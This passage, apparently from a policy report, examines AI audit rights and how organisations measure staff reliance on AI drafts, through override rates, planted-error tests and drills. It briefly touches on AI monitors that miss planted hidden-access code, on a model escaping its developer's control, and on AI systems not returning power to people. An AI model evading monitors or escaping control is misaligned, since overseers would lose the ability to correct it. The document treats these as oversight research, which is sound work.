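A right to see the benefits office's decision log is one kind of audit right. The value of an audit right depends on who may audit, what they may see and when, and what follows if they find a fault. Suppose the office's contract lets it inspect the provider's records once a year, on 30 days' notice, but sets no consequences for any fault it finds. The office could discover that the provider skipped its tests, but the contract would give it no way to make the provider act.

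A provider's own report, such as the test results an AI developer publishes with a new model, covers what the provider chose to test. In voluntary assurance, an outside firm does the checking, but the provider hires the firm, agrees the scope and can often keep the result private. A certificate shows that an organisation met a published standard at the time of the check. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, is mostly about an organisation's procedures, so a certified provider can still sell a summariser that leaves out doctors' letters. These documents can save an auditor a lot of work, but they don't entitle the office to answers the provider would rather not give.

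### Who holds the right

| Holder | What it can usually see | When | What it can do about a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | The provider's records and controls, as far as the contract allows | During the contract, on notice | Demand a repair, withhold payment or leave |
| Internal audit | The organisation's own files, logs and staff | At any time | Report to the board |
| Regulator | Whatever its statute covers | After a complaint or on its own initiative | Order changes or impose a fine |
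| National audit office | Public bodies' files, systems and staff | In its own programme of audits | Publish, and report to parliament |
| Person affected | Her own data and an explanation | After the decision | Complain, appeal or sue |

Contracts usually give the buyer a right to audit the provider. This does little to check the buyer's own reliance on AI, because the evidence of that reliance is in the buyer's offices. Internal auditors can watch caseworkers use the AI's drafts, but they work for the organisation that benefits from the high quota. A regulator or national audit office is independent of the organisation but may take years to audit it.

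A claimant has the strongest reason to examine how a decision was made, but can see the least of the system that made it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people in this position can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. Such an explanation could help a disability claimant contest the refusal of her claim, but she couldn't learn from it that the system had left out medical letters in a thousand other claims.

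### What each level of access can reveal

An auditor's access can range from a folder of documents to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

| Access | What it can reveal about the model | What it can reveal about its use |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Design, test results and known limits, as the provider describes them | The official procedure, quotas and training |
| Queries only | How the output changes with the input | Almost nothing |
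| Logs | Errors on real cases | What reviewers opened, how long they took and what they changed |
| Code and weights | Faults that ordinary queries are unlikely to trigger | Almost nothing |
| Staff interviews | Problems that developers know about but never wrote down | Why reviewers follow or reject the drafts |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. "White-box" access to the model's weights and internal calculations lets them run stronger attacks on it. "Outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results helps them decide what to test.

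A calculation about rare faults shows part of the problem. Suppose the drafting system fails on one claim in 10,000, when a form contains an unusual combination of answers. An auditor who runs 1,000 random claims has a chance of

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095

of seeing the fault even once. If she has the weights, she can calculate which changes to the input push the output towards an error, and search in that direction instead of waiting to get lucky.

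*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later in 2024, is more favourable to queries. It treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the auditor gets concrete evidence about the actual system, can repeat tests easily and doesn't need to understand the model's inner workings. Query access also carries fewer risks than stronger access. The two positions are compatible, but it remains an open question which cases justify stronger access. The EU's AI Act gives one answer for high-risk systems. Under Article 74, authorities can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have found that other tests and documents don't settle the matter.

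An auditor who runs queries must test the version the office uses, with the office's instructions and search tool attached. A clean result on the model alone is weak evidence about a system whose search tool never retrieves page 41.

To audit reliance on AI, an auditor needs access to decision logs and to staff at work, whereas most of this debate is about access to the model. By reading the logs and observing Moss, the caseworker in the log, an auditor might learn within a week that Moss had opened only the claim form. She would not need access to the model to find this out, and she could study the drafting system for a year with full access to its weights without learning it.

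### The right that European banks have

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. The strictest terms, in Article 30, apply to services that support a "critical or important" function. Contracts for these services must give the firm, anyone it appoints and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", including the right to copy relevant documents on site. The supplier must cooperate fully, and no other contract or policy may limit these rights in practice.

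Article 28 requires the firm to decide in advance, according to risk, how often it will audit and what it will look at. If the service is technically complex, the firm must verify that the auditors have the skills to assess it. The firm must be able to end the contract over a significant breach, a material change in the supplier's situation or proven weaknesses in how the supplier manages risk. Article 30 requires a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the firm moves to another supplier or takes the work in-house. The firm must also document and test an exit plan.

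Suppose a bank's loan officers work from drafts written by a hosted language model. DORA defines technology services broadly, so the model would probably count as one. The strict terms apply if lending decisions are a critical function that the model supports, and the bank makes that judgement first. But DORA also requires the bank to tell its regulator when a function "has become" critical or important. This requirement is unusual, and it is useful for systems that a bank installs as a convenience and later can't do without.

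A large cloud company serves thousands of customers from the same data centres and would struggle to let each of them send inspectors. DORA lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance if an audit would affect other customers' rights, and it refers to "a pool of auditors". In a pooled audit, several customers send one team and share the report. European banks and insurers have audited big cloud companies this way since before DORA, through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group. If an audit costs €300,000 and 30 banks split the cost equally, each pays €10,000, and the supplier hosts one audit team instead of 30.

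The team looks at what the customers have in common, such as data centre security, so it has no reason to study how one bank's loan officers use one model. A bank that has paid its €10,000 may also consider its auditing done for the year.

Supplementary EU rules from 2024 allow firms to use pooled audits and suppliers' certificates, but for critical services firms may not rely on certificates and suppliers' reports alone over time. In a question to EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, one enquirer called the wording of the main right, "unrestricted rights of access", "very troublesome" and suggested that it contradicts a national law on communications services.

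DORA also lets EU supervisors inspect the largest suppliers. They can demand records, summon a supplier's representatives for explanations and enter its premises. In November 2025 the supervisors named the first 19 critical suppliers, which included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company that mainly develops AI models. A bank that gets its model through one of those clouds may benefit indirectly from the inspections, but a bank that buys directly from a model developer can rely only on its own contract.

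A supplier that refuses access faces a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. With yearly turnover T, the maximum is about

0.01 × (T/365) × 182 ≈ 0.005T,

or half a percent of a year's turnover. For a company with €100 billion in turnover, that is €500 million. The penalty enforces access, however. A supplier that opens its doors, reports as required and then rejects the supervisors' recommendations doesn't incur it, although national regulators have some power over the banks that use it. Inspections outside the EU also need the supplier's consent, and the foreign authorities must not object, which matters because so many of the suppliers are American.

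DORA comes closer than most audit rules to a check on reliance, because it requires a tested exit plan, which is a form of fallback. Yet a bank could pass the test by moving its loan drafting from one language model to another, without checking whether loan officers could still assess applications without AI. A regulator could check this by asking for an exit test in which staff take over the work.

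### What national audit offices have found

The Netherlands Court of Audit has been examining government algorithms for longer than most national auditors. Its *Understanding algorithms* (2021) presented a framework for checking them, which the court developed in consultation with government organisations because the government had none.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) applied the framework to nine algorithms in current use. The auditors chose them partly for their effect on citizens and the risk of irresponsible use, so the results don't represent Dutch government algorithms in general. Three met all the basic requirements: the systems that assess drivers' medical fitness, match traffic fines to number plates and check the regularity of benefit payments. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which of their staff had access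 to the algorithm and its data.

Two organisations had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. It took a national auditor to discover that one of them, the National Office for Identity Data, couldn't independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photo quality correctly.

The state secretary for digitisation took immediate action, but the police and the migration service reacted differently. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called their response "particularly worrying" because it seemed at odds with her intentions. The auditors could publish this criticism and urge the responsible minister to step in, but they couldn't make the police change anything. In its annual report for 2023, the Dutch data protection authority warned that "very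 little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry into the childcare benefits scandal, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

The 2022 audit also touched on what happens when an organisation gives up a system. The Social Insurance Bank had switched off an algorithm that assessed applications for personal budgets. Its staff then had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse, but the bank could manage without the algorithm. Most organisations do not know whether they could manage without theirs.

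The Netherlands Court of Audit then published a broader survey, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). Seventy organisations reported 433 AI systems that they used or had used, 167 of them still experimental. For 35 percent of the systems in use, they didn't know whether the system met expectations, in some cases because nobody had set goals beforehand. They had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of all the systems, and had published only 5 percent in the government's public register of algorithms. The auditors also concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. The survey relied on the organisations' own answers, so it leaves out any tool, such as a summariser, that an office had forgotten about.

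The register had grown to 1,000 algorithms by September 2025, according to a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). That total includes algorithms that aren't AI, so it doesn't show how far the 5 percent has risen.

In May 2026 the Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) reported on iTrechter, a police system that searches data from sensors such as number-plate cameras for patterns that might indicate crime. *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* describes how a highway team uses it. When a vehicle matches a profile, the system produces a "hit", and officers decide from experience which hits to follow up. A hit alone is not enough for them to use their powers.

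The auditors checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. But the police did not track how many hits from this team's profiles officers had followed up, or how many of those had led to anything. The police described systems like iTrechter as very valuable at a time of growing threats and budget cuts, but had no figures to show it. An auditor would also need those figures to judge how much the team relied on the system.

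The software was so outdated that iTrechter might fail beyond repair, and the police had been planning for five years to replace it. The auditors added, in answers to parliament, that about half of the profiles they examined lacked an explicit explanation of why the personal data was necessary (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). The police had also taken no measures against indirect discrimination.

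Audit offices elsewhere have found similar gaps. In February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office judged the tax office's arrangements for adopting AI only partly effective. The New York State Comptroller used an inexpensive and fairly effective way to audit an inspector: it re-examined companies that New York City had already reviewed, and found that the city's enforcement of its hiring law was weak.

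### Audits of AI developers

Illinois has gone further than other American states in requiring audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, they must hire an independent auditor each year.

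The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of such models, and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain each deviation. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the audit requirement with the laws of California and New York, which generally have developers assess and disclose their own risk management.

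Developers partly set the standard they are audited against. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that each company writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the audits check that the company follows it. A company with a vague framework may therefore pass more easily than one with a demanding framework, though both must publish their frameworks.

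SB 315 defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That definition does not cover a benefits office that wrongly refuses 10,000 claims because its staff approve a model's drafts without reading them. The law comes closest to addressing reliance on AI in its rules on developers' use of their own models. According to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill that the legislature passed requires the framework to address risks from a company's internal use of its models, and requires large developers to send the state periodic summaries of their assessments. An auditor might therefore ask whether engineers can still review the code that a model writes for them, but she would have to connect the question to a catastrophe, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

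Two California bills from 2025 took other approaches. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but would not have specified what they should examine. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify models, and that developers of certified models gain a defence in some lawsuits over harm. This would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also to prefer a lenient certifier.

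The Associated Press reported that the accord President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. None of these four measures requires an auditor to examine how customers rely on the models.

### Objections to audit rights

Many buyers probably never use the rights they negotiate. An audit takes staff time and can sour relations with a provider that the buyer needs, and there seem to be no public figures on how often customers go through with one. A right can still deter without anyone using it, provided that

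p·d·F > C,

where p is the chance of an audit, d the chance that it finds the fault, F the provider's loss if it does, and C what the provider saves by cutting the corner. Say the provider saves €100,000 by not testing a new version and would lose a €500,000 contract if caught. With a one-in-ten chance of an audit and an even chance of detection, its expected loss is €25,000, and it skips the tests. The buyer would have to audit in more than four years out of ten to change that. So the deterrence argument is sound in principle but doesn't excuse a buyer who never audits, because providers notice.

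Providers also worry about trade secrets, which is reasonable for model weights because a competitor could copy them. But auditors can work on the provider's premises and sign confidentiality agreements. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court required companies to submit disputed secrets to a regulator or judge, who decides what the person seeking access may see. Much of the evidence about reliance isn't the provider's secret, including Moss's reading times and quota, which belong to the office.

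The complaint that audits favour big suppliers is harder to answer. An audit that costs €40,000 in staff time takes 8 percent of revenue from a supplier with €500,000 in sales, but only 0.04 percent from one with €100 million. If small suppliers leave the market, buyers become more dependent on the few that remain. Pooled audits help, and buyers can ask for less where less is at stake. DORA allows very small financial firms to agree to have an independent third party do the auditing, but the supplier appoints that third party, which puts its independence in doubt.

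*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides good experimental evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Under this system, auditors of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others re-check some of the readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then polluted less.

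Illinois has adopted a weaker safeguard. Its law is the first in the country to require independent third-party safety audits of such models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but the developer still hires the auditor and could hire someone else next year. A smokestack reading is easier to falsify, and to re-check, than a judgement about AI safety, so the effect may differ in size from the one in Gujarat, but AI auditors surely have the same incentive to please the companies that hire them.

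Another complaint is that auditors check paperwork rather than practice. The iTrechter audit suggests that the two can differ in either direction. The police had never done the privacy assessment that the law required, yet they limited many of the privacy risks, for instance by having a prosecutor approve each profile. An auditor with a checklist would have recorded a failure and missed these controls. In the benefits office, the same auditor might record a success because the manual tells caseworkers to open every file, even if they don't. The remedy is to have auditors redo some of the work. If they choose 50 refusals themselves and decide them from the original files, they will learn things that are not in the manual.

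### What makes a right usable

The deterrence formula also shows that money is best spent on audits, which raise p, and on skilled auditors, who raise d. The benefits office needs an auditor who knows disability claims at least as much as it needs one who knows language models, since only someone who knows the claims will notice that a summary should have mentioned standing. If no one at the office still has that knowledge, it may have to borrow an auditor from an office that still decides claims by hand.

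Contracts should set deadlines both for giving auditors access and for responding to their findings. They could give the provider ten working days to hand over logs for cases the auditor has chosen, because a provider with three months and a free choice of cases can present whatever it likes. The organisation should then have to say in writing, by a fixed date, what it will do about each fault. Without that date, it can keep putting off a fix, however many audits it undergoes. The police have intended to replace iTrechter for five years.

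F is the hardest part to get right. An office can threaten to cancel the contract, but if it has no fallback, the provider knows it won't follow through. Smaller consequences are more believable. The office could agree beforehand to cut the daily quota from 80 to 32, the level at which a caseworker can fully check every draft, if an audit finds more than a set share of wrong decisions. The lower quota would stay in place until a second audit shows an improvement. A bad audit would then create problems for the managers who set the quota, and claimants would wait longer for their decisions. If the office says it can't lower the quota even for a month, the auditor should report that too.

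## How to measure reliance and when to act on it

An agreement to cut caseworkers' quotas when too many decisions are wrong will work only if the benefits office can tell how many are wrong. Somebody has to choose a figure to watch and decide how bad it must get before the office acts, even if the contract lets the office suspend the drafting system, the log holds 200,000 entries and the auditor has access to everything.

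The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that human reviewers reject or change. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, a 2026 interview published by the American research organisation RAND, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking this rate over time, along with how long people have to decide and how many tasks a system handles.

### Why the override rate is ambiguous

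Suppose a share e of the system's outputs are wrong. Reviewers catch a share d of the wrong outputs and mistakenly reject a share f of the correct ones. The override rate is

e·d + (1 − e)·f.

If reviewers correct every error they catch, the share of decisions that go out wrong is

e·(1 − d) + (1 − e)·f.

Like the approval rate for Claude Code, an override rate of 3 percent can describe very different offices.

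| Drafts that are wrong (e) | Wrong drafts caught (d) | Correct drafts rejected (f) | Override rate | Decisions that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| 10% | 30% | 0% | 3% | 7% |
| 0% | – | 3% | 3% | 3% |

A trend is ambiguous too. If the rate falls from 3 to 1 percent, the provider may have improved the model or the caseworkers may have stopped reading.

An average can also hide which decisions managers review carefully. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes hiring managers who weigh up a successful candidate's score and answers but reject low-scoring candidates with a click. An employer that tested only the shortlist would conclude that its managers were careful, so it needs separate figures for rejected candidates.

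### Planted-error tests

A planted-error test measures d directly by counting the known errors reviewers catch in their ordinary work. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI's judgement in science, recommends establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy and introducing one known change. In the benefits office, two experienced caseworkers could agree that a claim should succeed. A tester would then give a colleague a draft refusal that ignores the doctor's letter. The catch would count only if the colleague cited the letter.

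Suppose reviewers catch 48 of 60 planted errors, or 80 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 68 to 88 percent. This result rules out a detection rate of 30 percent, but it can't show whether the office meets a standard of 75 percent. If reviewers caught 480 of 600, the interval would narrow to about 77 to 83 percent. Sixty errors are far too few to rank ten caseworkers, who would see six each.

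The planted errors should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Seven errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. People may differ from AI reviewers, and nobody knows how closely these errors resemble those in real papers. Still, an office that planted only false statements would not learn whether people notice missing doctors' letters.

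The test also needs to include correct drafts, because a caseworker who rejects every draft catches every planted error. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the study can't show which system would be the most useful reviewer.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for AI developers. They would plant flaws across their agents' work, such as code that gives attackers hidden access, and count those that neither AI monitors nor staff find. Suppose the monitors catch 90 of 100 flaws and staff catch two of the other ten. Only 8 percent get through, but staff missed eight of the ten flaws that the monitors missed, which would matter a great deal if the monitors failed. Developers would also measure the delays from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to repair.

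For agents, testers may need to plant errors in the agent's steps as well as in its final output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing outputs alone. For example, a well-written letter refusing a claim doesn't show whether the agent opened another claimant's file.

### What airports have learned

Airports have planted errors in routine work for years, using a method called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 for people monitoring radar and for industrial inspectors.

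Airports typically insert fake threat images into the X-rays of 1 to 4 percent of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it planted the image. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a set threshold.

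The practice is also meant to keep screeners alert. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when these appear in 2 percent of images than when they appear in half. Caseworkers may likewise catch a smaller share of errors as a drafting system improves, so d could fall as e falls. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes laboratory experiments on whether planted targets help people find rare ones, including targets that look different from those planted. The equivalent question for an office is whether practice at spotting missing medical letters also helps caseworkers notice a wrong date.

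Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50 percent higher odds of passing. However, the planted images were easier, and screeners found a larger share of them than the 79 percent of items they found in covert tests.

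*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) gives one reason for the difference. In the study, 83 screeners examined images from an airport where about one planted image in six looked artificial. Unnatural alignment with other items made threats easier to spot, but removing it would have raised the share of missed threats only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. The simplicity of some bags mattered more, since the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower without them. An office that tests its caseworkers by planting errors in short, tidy files would similarly overestimate how many errors they catch.

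The time of day at which a test is run also matters. CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation security research centre, cites a study of planted images in which busy screeners' detection began to fall after ten minutes. A test run only at nine in the morning would miss any such decline.

### Planting errors in live cases

When an airport screener finds a planted image, the software removes it and she examines the bag again. A benefits office that plants errors to test its caseworkers needs an equally dependable way to undo them. If a caseworker signs a planted refusal and the letter goes out, a disabled person loses her income because of a test.

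The office could avoid this by using closed claims with the names and dates changed. Caseworkers might recognise them as old, and the office would need legal authority to reuse them because the files contain real people's medical details. Alternatively, the office could use live claims. Another caseworker would first decide each claim from the file, and the office would keep the correct letter ready and block the planted one automatically. At 24 minutes a claim, preparing 60 tests this way would take 24 hours of work.

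*Human review*, part of the ICO's audit guidance, lists "mystery shopping" as an option. Testers supply deliberately misleading information to check that human review is meaningful. It seems fair to tell staff that such tests take place, but not when. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that their work included tests.

Disciplining a caseworker over a handful of misses would be less fair. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend at least 0.8 where a score has consequences for the individual, and reaching that level took between 159 and 324 images per half-year. If the office planted errors in 1 percent of a caseworker's 80 daily drafts, she would see about 100 in six months. On the airport's figures, that is enough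 to compare groups roughly but not to justify sending her a warning letter.

### Checks that use ordinary work

In a blind second decision, another caseworker decides the same claim from the file without seeing the draft or the first decision. Like the office's 200-case test before purchase, this gives an estimate of e. Comparing the second decisions with those issued can also reveal missed errors and correct drafts that someone rejected. A disagreement doesn't show who was right, so a third person has to settle it. The office should also have two people decide some claims independently. If they disagree in 8 percent of cases, a 10 percent disagreement with the system may be due more to the rules than to the software.

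Review time can show that somebody did not read a document. Moss had the 12-page claim form in her log open for just over three minutes, but reading it would take six even at a brisk two pages a minute. Tools that speed up review don't necessarily improve it. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a redesigned display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy.

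Appeals reveal real errors, but late and selectively. If 100 of 1,000 refused claimants appeal and 40 win, at least 4 percent of the refusals were wrong. The other 900 people may have accepted a correct decision or been too ill to fight a bad one. Appeals also don't reveal payments made in error, because nobody appeals against those. *You shall not pass*, a study of fake identity documents, describes a similar imbalance, in which a cashier who rejects a genuine card soon hears about it but may never learn that she accepted a false one.

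AI developers can count the defects found after review. Chan and colleagues propose recording when each defect in AI-generated work is found, how serious it is and how much AI helped with the review. If reviewers find 40 defects and another ten surface later, the reviewers caught at most 80 percent of the defects, since others may never surface.

An office should also check what happens after an override. A caseworker whose manager reverses half her overrides has little effective control, however many errors she spots. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls arrangements that keep the appearance of control but weaken it in practice "fictional human oversight". It recommends examining the quality of overrides, how often staff escalate cases, near misses and whether reviewers could change outcomes.

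None of these checks shows whether the office could manage without the system. To find out, the office needs a drill in which staff decide ordinary claims with the drafts, summaries and search tool switched off. It would count how many claims they finish and have others check the decisions. A drill on a quiet Friday with the most experienced caseworkers would show little about how the office would cope with a week-long failure in January.

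### RAND's model of decisive coalitions

These checks suit an office where one person signs each decision. In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory to consider groups that decide together. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes this theory as the study of how to combine voters' possibly conflicting preferences into a compromise.

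A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if it would no longer be decisive without any one of its members. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

In a hypothetical committee of five people that funds community projects by majority vote, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens if AI reduces the committee's role in different ways.

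| Committee | Minimal decisive coalitions | Members in each | Made up only of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three people, after two seats disappear | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Three people and two AI systems with votes | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Five people choosing from an AI system's shortlist | 10 | 3 | 10 |

Moon and Boudreaux call the loss of human seats disenfranchisement and the gain of AI votes enfranchisement. When two AI systems replace two people, the number and size of the coalitions stay the same and only their members change, so the committee needs all three metrics.

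The shortlist is an example of agenda control, in which an AI system shapes the alternatives that people see. If the system picks five of 40 applications, the committee can't fund any of the other 35, even if all five members agree, unless they are allowed to reopen the list. A count based only on votes wouldn't show this influence, so the committee would need to keep the full list of applications, the shortlist, the votes and a record of how often members added a project. Two members could also draw up their own shortlist from a random batch of applications before seeing the system's.

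The model describes an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from it: the AI systems would have to give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing the systems would be costly. But a single decisive coalition isn't alarming in itself, since a caseworker who alone decides the claims assigned to her fits that description. The concern depends on who belongs to the coalition and whether anyone can replace them.

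A committee that bases the model's inputs on its written rules would also miss habitual deference to the system. Five members who always fund the project the system ranks highest would still form ten all-human coalitions in the model. To find out whether members were deciding anything, the committee would need to plant errors in the system's recommendations or have members vote without seeing them.

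Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, and that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. Drills are one way to assess this. RAND is still developing what Boudreaux calls "agency audits", which would examine how a new model might affect human decisions.

### From a finding to a decision

The benefits office should fix its thresholds before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, managers who have built a budget around 80 claims a day may find reasons to accept whatever figure comes back. One defensible limit, L, is the error rate that caseworkers achieved by hand. If they rarely reject correct drafts, they meet the limit when

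d ≥ 1 − L/e.

With L at 5 percent and e at 10 percent, reviewers must catch at least half of the wrong drafts. If only 4 percent of drafts are wrong, the office would meet its limit without any review. It might reasonably set a stricter limit for refusals, because a mistaken refusal harms claimants more than a mistaken approval.

The office also has to decide whether the best estimate or the lower end of the interval must meet its standard. If the standard is a detection rate of 75 percent, 48 catches out of 60 would pass on the best estimate but not on the lower end. Using the lower end protects claimants better but requires much larger tests.

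Somebody must then have the power to act. Arthur Sidney, a lawyer and former congressional chief of staff, argues in the Nextgov article *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* that an agency should name a person who can halt or narrow a system's use without first going through legal, procurement, technical and managerial reviews. In the benefits office, the head of appeals would be a better choice than the manager responsible for clearing the queue, who has more reason to protect the quota.

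Without suspending the system, the office can lower the quota, bring back staff or stop using the system for certain claims. Leaving the provider is worthwhile if another system would do better, or if the office has rebuilt enough capacity to work by hand.

Courts could give agencies another reason to measure their reliance on AI. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that American agencies keep a file on each AI system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. A model update that in effect amends the rule an agency applies would require a new official process. Judges would defer to agencies that had audited their AI tools against set standards. This deference would reward honest audits, though much would depend on whether the standards covered an agency's reviewers as well as its models.

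### One cycle in the benefits office

In January the office sets a limit of 5 percent on wrong decisions, which was its caseworkers' old error rate, and gives the head of appeals the power to restrict the drafting system. In a September drill, ten caseworkers decide 150 claims by hand in a day, down from the 200 they once managed, and still get about 5 percent wrong.

On 9 November a tribunal allows the appeal in claim 20417, citing page 41. The contract requires the provider to hand over its retrieval records within ten working days, and the office matches them with its own log. In about 5,200 of 35,000 refusals since April, the system had left out a medical letter and the caseworker had never opened it. The override rate was 3 percent throughout, which managers had taken as a sign that the drafts were good.

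An auditor from a neighbouring office then plants 60 errors over two weeks. The caseworkers catch 18, so d is 30 percent, with an interval of about 20 to 43 percent. Experienced staff also decide 200 recent claims blind and find that 20 of the drafts were wrong, so e is 10 percent. Together these figures imply that about 7 percent of decisions are going out wrong. Given the sample size, the true e could be 7 percent, in which case the office would just meet its limit, but it had agreed to act on the best estimate.

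Sixteen of the 20 wrong drafts were among 60 refusals, and only four were among 140 approvals. The head of appeals therefore narrows the system's use. When it would refuse a claim, a caseworker now decides from the file without seeing the draft, while staff continue to skim the draft approvals. The expected share of wrong decisions falls to

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 2.9% ≈ 3.5%.

This takes a lot of staff time. In the drill, caseworkers spent 32 minutes on a claim by hand and 3 minutes on a skim. At that pace, ten caseworkers can finish about 410 claims a day instead of 800, so the office needs almost ten more to stop the queue growing. Reopening the 5,200 refusals would take another 350 working days of caseworker time. Three months later, the auditor repeats both tests on the provider's corrected version, and the head of appeals decides whether to restore the draft refusals, keep the restriction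 or begin leaving the provider.

### When measurement makes decisions worse

Any of these measures can become a target. Suppose 3 percent of drafts are wrong and caseworkers catch them all, but a manager thinks 3 percent is too low and demands an override rate of 10 percent. Caseworkers could comply only by rejecting about 7 percent of the correct drafts. Planted errors are harder to game, but some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and screeners say they sometimes recognise a planted image because it looks artificial. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over four years, and they couldn't separate the effect of better detection from that of familiarity with the images. They advise replacing the easy images when the average approaches 90 percent. An office should likewise keep changing its planted errors and compare the scores with blind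 second decisions.

More human involvement can also lower accuracy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) counts the risks that human intervention introduces among those that effective oversight should reduce. Review improves accuracy only when

e·d > (1 − e)·f.

If 1 percent of drafts are wrong, and caseworkers catch 80 percent of those but reject 2 percent of the correct ones, they fix eight errors in every 1,000 claims and introduce about 20. The office would do better to issue the drafts and check a sample. This is a strong objection to adding reviewers by default, but an office has to measure f to know whether it applies. Thresholds should therefore allow an office to widen a system's use as well as narrow it.

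### Whether such programmes improve decisions

The airport research is good evidence that planted tests can measure a reviewer's performance, but weaker evidence that they improve it. Regular practice and feedback could plausibly make screeners better, but *You shall not pass* describes a divided literature on whether feedback helps people detect rare fake documents. The evidence is even thinner for AI systems. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on human oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks.

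Benefits offices could run a randomised trial in which half their teams receive planted errors with feedback, then compare both halves through blind second decisions six months later. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners about such trials of AI and describes emerging aids, including standard libraries of tasks.

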